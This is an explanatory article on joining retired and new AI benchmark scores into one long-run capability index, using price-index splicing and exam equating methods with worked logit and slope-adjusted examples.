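# Joining retired and new AI benchmarks into one long-run capability index

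## Why scores on AI benchmarks do not form a long series

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to many AI models, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right, from 0% to 100%. Some benchmarks consist of school mathematics or multiple-choice science questions, while others require a model to repair software or play an unfamiliar game. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and forecasters and governments use them to track how fast the technology is advancing.

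Most AI benchmarks yield only a short series of useful scores. A benchmark that is too hard for the best models one year is often easy for the next year's models, and researchers then replace it with a harder one, on which scores start again near zero. A capability index is an attempt to join these short series by using many benchmark scores to estimate a single number for each model, meant to be comparable across years. Statistical offices and exam boards have long faced the same difficulty. Statistical offices publish price indices that run for decades although most of the products in them have changed, and exam boards place candidates who sat different papers on one scale.

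### The band in which a test works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, illustrates the basic problem with two bad models that both score 0%, although one is far worse than the other. This is a floor effect. A ceiling effect occurs when a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. Differences in capability produce differences in score only between these extremes.

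A benchmark's effective range may be narrower than 0% to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and that mistakes in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below full marks. On such a test, a model that scores 27% may be doing little more than guessing, and 96% may be the highest achievable score.

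Scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of puzzle tests from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, have bunched at both the top and the bottom of the scale. In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In November 2026, ARC Prize's results page listed ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at exactly 98.5% on this test. Seven of the ten also had scores on the newer ARC-AGI-3, and those ranged from 35% to 100%, though the test setups may have differed. A few months earlier, in May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and a gap of 0.25 percentage points is weak evidence for ranking two models.

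The width of the useful band depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If a test has 100 questions ranging from secondary-school to olympiad level, a model below the easiest question scores 0, a model above the hardest scores 100, and the score rises with capability in between. Spreading the same 100 questions from primary school to research mathematics would widen the band, but it would leave only a few questions at each level, so the test would measure each level less precisely.

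### How fast benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) splits this into two conditions: the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and those scores are close to the highest level the benchmark allows. If the top models cluster at a lower score, such as 40%, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still score well above the others.

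To put a number on the clustering, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, and compare the gap with the standard error (SE) of that gap, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and values of 0.7 or more count as high. By that measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, or nearly half, had high or very high saturation. This count is less reliable than their ranking of the benchmarks, because it depends more on how the formula treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root when they compute the error. On a 400-question test with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93%, that gives an index of 0.93 (very high). Using the full 400 questions gives 0.24 (low). In their sensitivity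 check, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes after this change, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.92.

Of benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, against 43% of those released within the previous two years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret did not make saturation less likely, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues still listed ARC-AGI as unsaturated in February 2026, nine months before the ten-way tie at 98.5%.

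Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, which was released in March 2026. It places a model in small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and even the goal. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored below 1%. By 9 July the best entry on the results page had 7.78%, and on 24 July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model on the standard setup. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the same setup in November, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

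Those are the cautious figures. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's own models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, less than six months after the benchmark's launch, and OpenAI declared the benchmark saturated in *GPT-6 Astra*. Samuel Albanie, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, responded to the November result with "arc-agi-3 is dead" (quoted by Mowshowitz). ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, remained a useful test from 2019 to 2024.

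### Two models and no useful test in common

Benchmarks' short lives are a problem mainly because new models are mostly not run on all the old benchmarks, nor old models on all the new ones. Developers see no point in running a model on a test where it will score near the maximum, and many old models are never run again. Even when someone fills in a missing score, it is often at the bottom or top of the test's range.

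Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. It publishes scores on three mathematics tests of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (word problems for schoolchildren), OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for a mathematics competition) and FrontierMath (problems at or near research level). The table shows the scores of five models from its data, with a dash where there is no score.

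| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Feb 2023 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | Jul 2024 | 91% | 7% | – |
| o3-mini (high) | Jan 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Aug 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 were released less than two and a half years apart, but the only test they share is OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 is clearly better, but the test can't measure how much better because it is too hard for GPT-4, which scores 1%, the same as the much weaker Llama 3-8B. LLaMA-65B and GPT-5 have no tests in common.

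An older and a newer benchmark can be linked through their overlap, the models with scores on both. The overlap between GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME is poor, with only five models in these data. All five score at least 82% on GSM8K, the easier test, and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so each is near the edge of both bands. Other benchmarks of middling difficulty can help fill the gap, but the full record is also sparse. Ho and colleagues worked with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping every model with three benchmarks or fewer. About four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark still had no score.

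Joining raw scores from different benchmarks into one series gives nonsense. Entries in the annual ARC Prize competition reached 53.5% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 91.25% for 2026. The score fell in 2025 because the organisers moved from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks take a person about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. A single series of these scores would wrongly show AI getting much worse in 2025 and then recovering.

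### The price index as a model

A consumer price index tracks the prices of a basket of things households typically buy, such as food, transport and health care. Statisticians calculate how much a household would have to spend to keep its consumption at the same level over time, according to Modern Diplomacy's *New manual helps countries measure inflation by tracking prices* (2020). Goods often disappear from shops, and the index has to continue without them.

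Suppose the basket contains a phone that costs €400 in January and €420 in March. With January set at 100, the March index is 105. A better phone also goes on sale in March, for €600. In April the old phone is no longer sold and the new one costs €588. The statistician compares each phone only with itself. The new phone's price fell by 2% between March and April, so the April index is 105 × 0.98 = 102.9. Comparing €588 with €420 would instead give a 40% rise in one month. The statistician leaves the €180 difference between the two phones in March out of the index, assuming that it reflects the new phone's better quality.

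A capability index borrows this arrangement, with models in the place of months.

| Price index | Capability index |
|---|---|
| A good | A benchmark |
| The price of the good | A model's score on the benchmark |
| A month | A generation of models |
| The basket | The suite of tests |
| A good disappears from the shops | A benchmark saturates |
| A month in which shops sell both the old good and the new | The overlap: models with scores on both benchmarks |

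If the same model scores 85% on an old test and 30% on its replacement, the drop comes from the difference between the tests. Later models that score above 30% on the new test then extend the series that began with the old test.

### Where the likeness ends

A price can double and then double again, and a score of 60% cannot. That makes percentage changes in scores slippery. When a model improves from 80% to 90%, its successes rise by an eighth and its failures fall by half, and there is no reason to prefer either description. The usual repair is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

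logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 99% about 4.6. Scores below 50% mirror these, so 10% is about −2.2. The distance between two scores is now the same size whether we count successes or failures, with only the sign reversed, and the scale no longer has an upper or lower limit. It also stretches the extremes, so a rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5.

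Converting scores to logits cannot recover information that the test did not capture. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite logit. Near either end of the scale, the conversion magnifies differences due to luck as well as those due to skill. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer raises the logit by 0.04 at 50% and by 0.70 at 98%, so a single lucky guess near the ceiling can look like the improvement from one generation of models to the next.

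AI benchmarks also have no equivalent of the spending weights used in a consumer price index. Statisticians weight bread and rent by what households spend on them, and the purpose of the index determines whose spending counts. The IMF's *An Introduction to CPI Methodology* gives the example of an index for adjusting pensions, which may use the spending of pensioner households. A benchmark suite with twelve mathematics tests and two on long office tasks reflects what researchers found easy to build and mark, and there is no spending data to correct that balance.

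The deepest difference between a price index and a capability index is that prices share a unit. A euro is the same unit whether it buys bread or a phone, but a percentage point on GSM8K is not comparable to one on FrontierMath. Anyone building a capability index has to construct a common unit from the overlaps between benchmarks and set the scale's zero and step size by convention.

A benchmark can also become easier once its questions, or thousands of imitations of them, enter the training data, whereas a loaf of bread does not change when a statistician records its price. While checking Google's Gemini 3, the ARC Prize Foundation saw the model use the number-to-colour code of the ARC-AGI puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the benchmark. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI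 material. Economists who use benchmark scores in price indexes face the same problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses the scores to adjust a price index of AI services for quality, warns that they are of uneven provenance and that the benchmarks saturate and may leak into training data. In the paper's audit of the capability scale, one of the four inferences that lead from scores to index failed.

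### The order of work

Building an index begins with choosing the benchmarks, the scores to include and the weight of each test. The builder then joins the tests, either two at a time using models that took both, or all at once, as Epoch AI does for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Either way, the joins need checking. Small errors can add up along a chain of tests, refitting the index can change past values, a benchmark that links two eras may have become easier for newer models alone, and a better test setup can be mistaken for a better model. The builder should make these checks before asking what one unit of the index means, for instance in the length of task a model can complete, and how far people can rely on the index for forecasts or judgements about dangerous capabilities.

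## Choosing the benchmarks, the scores and the weights

The builder first decides what the index should measure, because general capability, skill in one field and economic value call for different sets of benchmarks. The ECI is an index of general capability that, in June 2026, combined scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

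Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, has a different aim for its Intelligence Index, which measures capability on tasks "reflecting real-world usage today" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Such an index should drop a test once the best models have saturated it, but a long-run index should keep the test because it still separates older models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, because it was saturated. In October, the company launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. In November, *The Price of Intelligence* used GPQA Diamond to set the zero point of a scale covering 782 models.

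The purpose also limits what the index covers. The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text tasks, and Artificial Analysis tests speech and other languages separately. A rise in the index is therefore weak evidence that models have improved in a language such as Swahili.

### Entry rules for models and benchmarks

According to Epoch AI's methodology, the ECI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the earlier rule, Ho and colleagues also required four benchmarks but set no limits on the scores, so a model that scored 0.99 on four easy tests could be included.

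A model that scores near a benchmark's maximum is hard to place on the index using that benchmark. In Epoch AI's fit, an increase in ECI from 145 to 155 raises the expected ARC-AGI score from 48% to 88%, but an increase from 165 to 175 raises it only from 98.4% to 99.8%.

A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0 and 1, because dropping them could bias the index. Suppose a model's true level on some test is 90%. If the builder kept only results below 90%, the index would leave out the model's lucky runs and underrate it.

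Under this rule, a new frontier model that scores above 90% on almost every benchmark can't enter the index until someone runs it on harder tests. This delay is likely to come just when people most want to know how capable the model is.

The index also needs rules for which benchmarks to include. *The Price of Intelligence* required each benchmark linking old and new models to have at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024. It also required the later models' scores to have a standard deviation of at least 0.10, which rules out saturated benchmarks.

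Index builders sometimes filter individual questions as well. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. For its index, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. Two models that solve all 30 of the removed questions and score 72% and 61% on the other 40 would score 84% and 78% on the full set, so removing the easy questions widens the gap between them from 6 points to 11. The removed questions are also the ones most likely to separate weaker, older models.

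Artificial Analysis has given more weight to tests with secret questions or answers, to make it harder for developers to game the results. Their share of the total weight rose from 20% in June 2026 to 60% in October. But outsiders cannot run an old model on a secret test to fill a gap in a long-run record.

### Where the scores come from

*The Price of Intelligence* uses 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks. Epoch AI ran the tests behind 23.3% of the scores, 33.9% came from third-party leaderboards, and the models' developers reported 26.0%. The remaining 16.8%, about 770 scores, have no attributed source.

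Epoch AI runs its own tests with a consistent setup, while the scores it collects from elsewhere generally come from varying setups, as Ho and colleagues note. Developers also choose which results to announce and have little reason to announce poor ones. A missing score may be a sign that the model did poorly, but a statistical fit usually treats it as missing by chance.

Independent testers also choose which models to include. Epoch AI prioritizes leading releases from the main laboratories. For the benchmarks it runs itself, it reports only models it can test directly, which excludes models deployed only inside a company, such as Google's PaLM and Gopher. The record is therefore more complete for well-known public models than for others.

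For each score, the builder should record who ran the test, when and where they published the result, and which versions of the model and benchmark they used. The builder can then refit the index without developers' scores, or without unattributed ones, and see which models change position. This check matters most for the tests that join one era to the next, where developers' scores are especially common.

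### Explicit weights in a fixed suite

The simplest way to build an index is to run every model on the same tests and average each model's scores. The Intelligence Index works this way. Its current version, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026 and contains nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category has 25% of the weight, but individual tests have between 5% and 15%.

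Nor do the published weights show how much each test affects the ranking, because that depends on how widely the scores spread. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 5 with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46, the best score for an open-weights model (one that anyone can download, though its developer had not yet released the weights). Two tests produce nearly 7 of the 12 points between them:

- Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks with 15% of the weight, has scores of 59% and 34%, which contribute 3.75 points.
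- HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions with 10% of the weight, has scores of 68% and 37%, which contribute 3.1 points.

Both tests joined the suite in version 5. Under version 4.3, the best open-weights model was only 3 points behind the leader. Much of the change between versions came from the new set of tests, so comparing the two could give the false impression that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

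The highest score on the index has gone up and down for the same reason. The Decoder, a news site, reported that it fell from 73 to 50 between versions 3 and 4. The later figures come from Artificial Analysis.

| Version | Date | Highest score | Change to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Late 2025 | 73 | – |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 50 | Three older tests replaced |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 60 | More weight on agentic tasks, which require many steps and the use of tools |
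| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | 63 | New AI graders |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 53 | GPQA Diamond dropped (in 4.2), harder coding tasks |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 58 | Two new tests, three upgraded, three removed |

Claude Opus 5 gives the cleanest comparison because Artificial Analysis rated it both before and after a version change. It scored 63 points in August under version 4.1.1 and 51 in September under version 4.3.

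Whether older models get updated scores depends on the size of the change. For the August update, Artificial Analysis restated all its published results, and most scores moved by less than a point. New tests are harder to apply to older models because someone has to run every model on them. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language models includes 87 that have pages on the Artificial Analysis site. Only 15 of them had a version 5 score on 2 November, six days after that version launched. The website Globaia, which charts AI progress, switched from the Intelligence Index to the ECI that month because version 5 covered only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023.

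Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but that the frontier was now moving too fast for it to wait. Updating is sensible if the index is used to choose a model this month. But a fixed suite fails as a long-run record at each change of version unless the builder links the versions through their overlap.

### Implicit weights in a fitted index

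The ECI has no published list of weights. It estimates capability and difficulty together, so a model can enter without taking every test. Each benchmark's influence depends on its slope (how sharply scores rise with capability) and its noise (how widely scores scatter around the fitted curve). For a model with expected score p, the influence is roughly

influence ∝ slope² × p(1 − p) / noise²

One extra point of capability changes the expected score by slope × p(1 − p). The scatter is proportional to noise × √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the change by the scatter and squaring the result gives the formula.

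Epoch AI uses the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty: ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with a slope of 0.08. If they also have the same noise, ARC-AGI has about seven times the influence of WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 145. For a model at 170, ARC-AGI is nearly saturated, and WeirdML has almost three times its influence. A fitted index therefore weights benchmarks differently for different models, which helps it span many years but makes it harder to know what a given score measures.

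The number of benchmarks in a field also affects the index. Ho and colleagues concede that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would effectively double its weight. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 150, its mathematics score implies 140, and the two tests have equal influence. The estimate is 145. Splitting the mathematics test into algebra and geometry, each still implying 140, lowers the estimate to (150 + 140 + 140) / 3 = 143.3, even though the model's answers are the same.

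The current ECI estimates noise separately for each benchmark, but this only slightly offsets the doubling of a test's influence when it is split in two. Suppose the original test has 400 questions, and models' scores scatter around the curve by 10 percentage points. At a score of 50%, luck in the choice of questions contributes 2.5 points of scatter on the full test and 3.5 points on each half. Most of the scatter comes from models' particular strengths and weaknesses, so the total rises only to about 10.3 points. Together, the halves still have about 1.9 times the influence of the original.

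Repeated scores can also give frequently reported results more weight. In *The Price of Intelligence*, 357 pairs of model and benchmark have more than one published score, averaging just over three each, and the fit treats every score as a separate observation.

One remedy is to group related tests into families and cap each family's total weight, so that a new version of an old test takes a share of the family's existing weight. The builder can also refit the index, leaving out one family each time, and should tell readers if a model's position depends heavily on one family.

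### What could replace spending weights

Splitting a category in a consumer price index does not change its total weight, because the weights come from household spending. If bread accounts for 4% of spending, statisticians can divide it into white bread at 3% and brown bread at 1%, and bread still has a weight of 4%. A capability index needs some outside measure to set its weights in the same way, and there are three main candidates.

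One option is to weight tests by usage, meaning how often people give models that kind of work. *The Price of Intelligence* tried usage weights on a related problem, measuring the price of AI services at constant quality. For 56 models in 2025, the estimated fall in price was about 86% a year without weights and 95% when each model counted in proportion to the text it processed on one marketplace, OpenRouter. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and these weights apply to models rather than to tests. A more serious problem with weighting tests by usage is that people mostly use models for things the models can already do, so a new skill would have little weight until after models had acquired it. Weighting by the amount of text processed would also favour wordy tasks over short, difficult ones.

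Economic value is closer to what many readers care about. Artificial Analysis publishes indices for single professions, weighted by how often each capability appears in the profession's real tasks. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. But frequency is only a rough guide to value, since an accountant may answer email every day and close the annual accounts once a year. Skills that matter mainly because they are dangerous, such as designing a pathogen, are part of very few jobs and would get almost no weight. Data are also scarce: the two benchmarks in *The Price of Intelligence* built expressly to measure economically valued work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, have scores for only eleven and twelve models, so they barely affect its scale.

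The remaining option is expert judgement, which can give weight to rare or future skills but depends on who the experts are and when they decide. Artificial Analysis gave its agents category 25% of the weight in January 2026 and raised it to 34% in June to put more emphasis on agentic work. The share was 30% in September and 25% in October, by which time the category had a new name and somewhat different contents. Each change may have been reasonable, but changing the weights changes an index even when the models' scores stay the same. The builder of a long-run index should fix the weights in advance and publish the results under at least one alternative set.

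### How the basket favours some developers

Developers' models have different strengths, so the choice of tests affects whose models rank higher. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with the scores their fitted index predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the two companies had optimised for different things.

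Ho and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two underlying dimensions explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was roughly general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. In those data, Claude models would have gained from more coding tests and lost ground with more mathematics tests. Ho and colleagues think their own set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

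Small changes in weight can also decide who leads today. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, six different models lead at least one of the nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overall, by 58 to 57. Opus leads on FrontierCode, a coding test, by 46% to 42%, and Astra leads on the CritPt physics questions by 72% to 61%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would add 1.5 points to Opus and about 3 to Astra, probably enough to put Astra first. (The calculation is approximate, because the totals are rounded and Astra's CritPt score comes from a lower effort setting than its total.)

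## Splicing two benchmarks through the models that took both

Splicing joins an old series to a new one by matching their values over a period that both cover. Statistical offices follow established rules for splicing whenever they replace the basket of goods behind a price index. The same method works on benchmarks, but test scores behave differently from prices, and a careless splice can be off by a factor of three or more.

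### How statistical offices join two series

The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a draft of the linking chapter in the 2020 edition of the international *Consumer Price Index Manual*, works through an example. An old price index is set to 100 in 2012, and its replacement, with a new basket, is set to 100 in 2017. Both are calculated for 2017, when the old index averages 130.133 and the new one 100, so the linking factor is 1.30133. Multiplying the new index by this factor puts it on the old index's level, and dividing the old index by it puts it on the new index's level. Percentage changes within each series stay the same either way.

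The result depends on which overlap period the statistician picks. In the same example, the old index, restated so that 2017 averages 100, is 101.0 in December 2017. The new index is 100.8 that month because its basket is different, and it rises to 101.7 in January 2018. Matching the two series over the whole of 2017 leaves the January figure at 101.7, while matching them in December alone raises it to 101.9. Annual inflation that January is 3.5% on the series joined in December and 3.2% on the new series.

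The IMF prefers a full year of overlap to a single month, since in any one month some seasonal products are missing or unusually priced. Its advice on economic output is more mixed. The *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* explains that linking on the fourth quarter alone gives the smoothest transition between years, but the linked quarters no longer agree exactly with the annual index. Linking on the whole year keeps that agreement but may create a jump between years. The two methods differ more when the fourth quarter's mix of goods is further from the whole year's mix.

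The choice of overlap matters only to the extent that the two series move differently during it. Old and new price indices contain mostly the same goods and move almost together, so the choice shifted the index by just 0.2 points. Two benchmarks can move very differently over the same models, so the choice can matter more when splicing them.

### Four models and two tests

In this example with invented scores, researchers ran three models on an old test A and three on a new test B. They ran M2 and M3 on both, so either model can link the two tests.

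| Model | Test A | Test B | Logit on A | Logit on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 40% | – | −0.41 | – |
| M2 | 70% | 5% | 0.85 | −2.94 |
| M3 | 90% | 20% | 2.20 | −1.39 |
| M4 | – | 60% | – | 0.41 |

To compare M4 with M1, a statistician who treated the scores like prices would set M1 to 100 and multiply ratios. M3 scores 90/40 = 2.25 times as much as M1 on test A, so its index is 225. M4 scores three times as much as M3 on test B, so its index is 675. Using M2 as the link instead gives M4 an index of 100 × 70/40 × 60/5 = 2,100.

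The second answer is 3.1 times the first because M3's score is 1.29 times M2's on test A and 4 times M2's on test B, and 4 divided by 1.29 is 3.1. Linking through either model would give the same answer only if the ratio of M3's score to M2's were the same on both tests.

### Why ratios fail for scores

When a shop replaces a product with a better one, a statistician can adjust for quality by multiplying the old price by a ratio or by adding a fixed sum. The IMF's *Missing Prices and Quality Adjustment* generally recommends the ratio because it stays valid whatever the price. An improvement worth 20% of the price at €10 is also worth 20% at €1,000. Exceptions include flat delivery charges, which have a fixed value in money.

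The ratio between two test scores depends on how high the scores are. A model at 90% can raise its score by a factor of at most 1.11, while a model at 5% can raise it twentyfold. The same gain in capability therefore gives a small ratio near the top of one test and a large ratio near the bottom of the next. Splicing makes this worse because the models that took both tests usually score near the top of the old one and near the bottom of the new one.

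Scores near the floor also depend heavily on luck. If test B has 100 questions, M2 got five right. One more right answer from M2 would cut M4's index from 2,100 to 1,750, and one fewer would raise it to 2,625. If M2 had got none right, the ratio would be undefined.

Another problem is that linking through M3 gave the smaller improvement when we counted successes, but gives the larger one when we count failures. M1 fails 60% of test A and M3 fails 10%, a sixfold improvement. On test B, M3 fails 80% and M4 fails 40%, a twofold improvement. M4 is therefore 12 times better than M1 with M3 as the link, but 4.75 times better with M2 as the link.

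Adding percentage points across the two tests can produce impossible scores. M4's lead over M1 is 50 + 40 = 90 points with M3 as the link and 30 + 55 = 85 points with M2, which would put M4 at 130% or 125% on test A. Adding points also assumes that a point on one test is worth a point on the other at every level. The two leads are close here only because the gap between M2 and M3 happens to be similar on both tests, at 20 points on A and 15 on B.

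### Adding logits

Converting scores to logits removes the ceiling and the floor. The gap between M1 and M3 is 2.60 logits on test A, and the gap between M3 and M4 is 1.79 logits on test B, so the total gap between M1 and M4 is 4.39 logits with M3 as the link. With M2 as the link, the total is 1.25 + 3.35 = 4.60 logits.

Adding logits is the same as multiplying odds, so this is still a ratio splice. M4's odds of success are 81 times M1's by the first link and 99.75 times by the second. Each figure is the product of the success ratio and the failure ratio from the two earlier attempts (6.75 × 12 and 21 × 4.75). Odds treat right and wrong answers alike, and the two links now differ by 23% instead of a factor of three.

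Logits must be added and never divided, because they can be negative. In an IMF example, a firm's change in inventories goes from −10 to +20, and the usual formula gives a meaningless growth rate of −300%. Dividing M2's logit by M1's on test A would give about −2.1, which is just as meaningless.

### Letting the slopes differ

The two logit answers still differ by 0.21 because M2 and M3 are 1.35 logits apart on test A and 1.56 apart on test B. If both tests measure the same ability, these gaps represent the same difference in capability, so one logit on B equals 1.35/1.56 = 0.866 logits on A.

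Such differences are normal, because scores rise more slowly on a test whose questions vary widely in difficulty. The figure of 4.39 above comes from adding 2.60 A logits to 1.79 B logits as if they were the same unit.

Converting the B logits before adding them gives:

- M3 as the link: 2.603 + 1.552 = 4.155
- M2 as the link: 1.253 + 2.902 = 4.155

Both links now give a distance of 4.16 A logits, which is the same as 4.80 B logits.

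| Method | M3 as the link | M2 as the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of scores (M1 = 100) | 675 | 2,100 |
| Percentage points above M1 | 90 | 85 |
| Logits above M1 | 4.39 | 4.60 |
| Logits above M1, slope adjusted | 4.16 | 4.16 |

Rounding too early removes even this agreement. With the slope rounded to 0.87, the links give 4.16 and 4.17. According to its *Linking of old and new indices*, the Statistics Bureau of Japan avoids this problem by rounding only at the final stage when an index passes through several base years, because rounding errors would otherwise accumulate at every link.

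The slope adjustment needs at least two link models. M3's scores of 90% on test A and 20% on test B fix one point on the line relating the two scales, but not the line's slope. A builder with only one link model has to assume a slope, and adding plain logits assumes a slope of 1.

Two link models provide just enough data to determine the line's slope and starting point. A straight line passes through any two points, so the perfect agreement in the last row of the table is guaranteed and would appear even if M2's score on B were a misprint.

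A third link model would make it possible to check the link. Suppose M5 scored 80% on test A and 15% on test B. The line through M2 and M3 predicts that a model with 15% on B should score 87% on A, so M5 is well off the line. A new line fitted to all three models has a slope of 0.83 and puts M4 3.90 logits above M1, instead of 4.16. It predicts test A scores of 67%, 85% and 88% for M2, M5 and M3, which actually scored 70%, 80% and 90%. These errors are the only evidence the builder has about how good the link is.

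### The same problem in exam halls

Exam boards call this equating or linking, and they usually do it with shared questions. In a common-item design, two groups of candidates take different exams that share some questions. In a common-person design, the exams share no questions, but some candidates take both. Splicing benchmarks through models is a common-person design, with the models as candidates.

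Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, the guide to a widely used program for analysing exams, describes both designs. The analyst first scores each exam on its own logit scale, then plots the shared candidates' results on one exam against those on the other. If the points follow a line with a slope near 1, the analyst only has to shift one scale until the two averages match. Using M2 and M3 together, that shift puts M4 4.50 logits above M1, midway between the results from linking through either model alone. Like the price statistician's full year of overlap, averaging across both models avoids relying on one possibly odd observation.

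When the slope is clearly different from 1, the analyst has to stretch the scale as well. Burga León (2008), in *Common-Item (or Common Person) Equating with Different Test Discriminations*, compares this with converting Fahrenheit to Celsius and gives the formula:

B result on the A scale = mean(A) + (B result − mean(B)) × SD(A) / SD(B)

The formula uses the means and standard deviations (SD) of the shared items or candidates. For M2 and M3, the SD ratio is 0.866, so the formula reproduces the 4.16 in the table.

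An ordinary regression line would be a poor substitute for the formula, because its slope depends on which test the analyst treats as the outcome. With M2, M3 and M5 as links, predicting A from B puts M4 at 3.72, while predicting B from A and inverting the equation puts it at 4.10. The formula gives 3.90 in both directions.

Burga León would expect to stretch the scale, using a slope other than 1, for tests from different publishers or in different formats, but would be reluctant to do so for two forms meant to be the same test. By that standard, most pairs of AI benchmarks should have their own slope, since different teams built them in different formats. If the slope is statistically indistinguishable from 1, a plain shift is enough.

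But the builder also needs enough data to estimate the slope. If tests A and B have 100 questions each, luck in the individual answers alone gives the slope of 0.866 a standard error of roughly 0.4. With only M2 and M3, the builder can't tell whether the true slope is 0.6, 1 or 1.2. On these calculations, M4 is therefore around 4 to 4.6 logits above M1, and there is no special reason to trust the figure of 4.16.

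The common-person design also requires each candidate's ability to stay the same between the two sittings because, as *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* points out, it controls only for stable differences in ability between candidates. A model with fixed weights does not learn between sittings the way a pupil might, but developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and testers may give it different tools or more time to reason on the second test.

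Linking two tests through the candidates who took both also shows whether the tests measure the same thing. If those candidates' results scatter widely around the line relating the two tests, some do relatively better on one test and some on the other, and a single scale for both is doubtful. *Common-person equating with the Rasch model* (1985), which linked 14 forms of a reading test that had no questions in common, lists this check in its abstract as an advantage of linking through people.

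### Choosing the link models

Winsteps recommends at least five shared candidates (here, models), spread over the range of ability. A link through only one is too fragile, and a link through three becomes unreliable if one or two give odd results. The spread matters as much as the number. GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME share five models, which is enough, but the link is weak because the models' scores are bunched at the extremes of both tests.

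A link model should score well away from the floor and ceiling of both tests, because near either end a single question can change the result substantially. M2 got only five of the 100 questions on test B right. With four right, the slope would be 0.75 and M4 would be 3.95 logits above M1. With six right, the slope would be 0.99 and the distance 4.37 logits. One question changes the result by about as much as the choice between the methods does.

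M4 makes the problem worse because it is 1.79 logits above M3 on test B, a larger gap than the 1.56 between M2 and M3. The builder has to extend the line beyond the link models to reach it, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with that distance. A link model that scored 45% on test B would help more than another that scored 10%, provided it was still below test A's ceiling.

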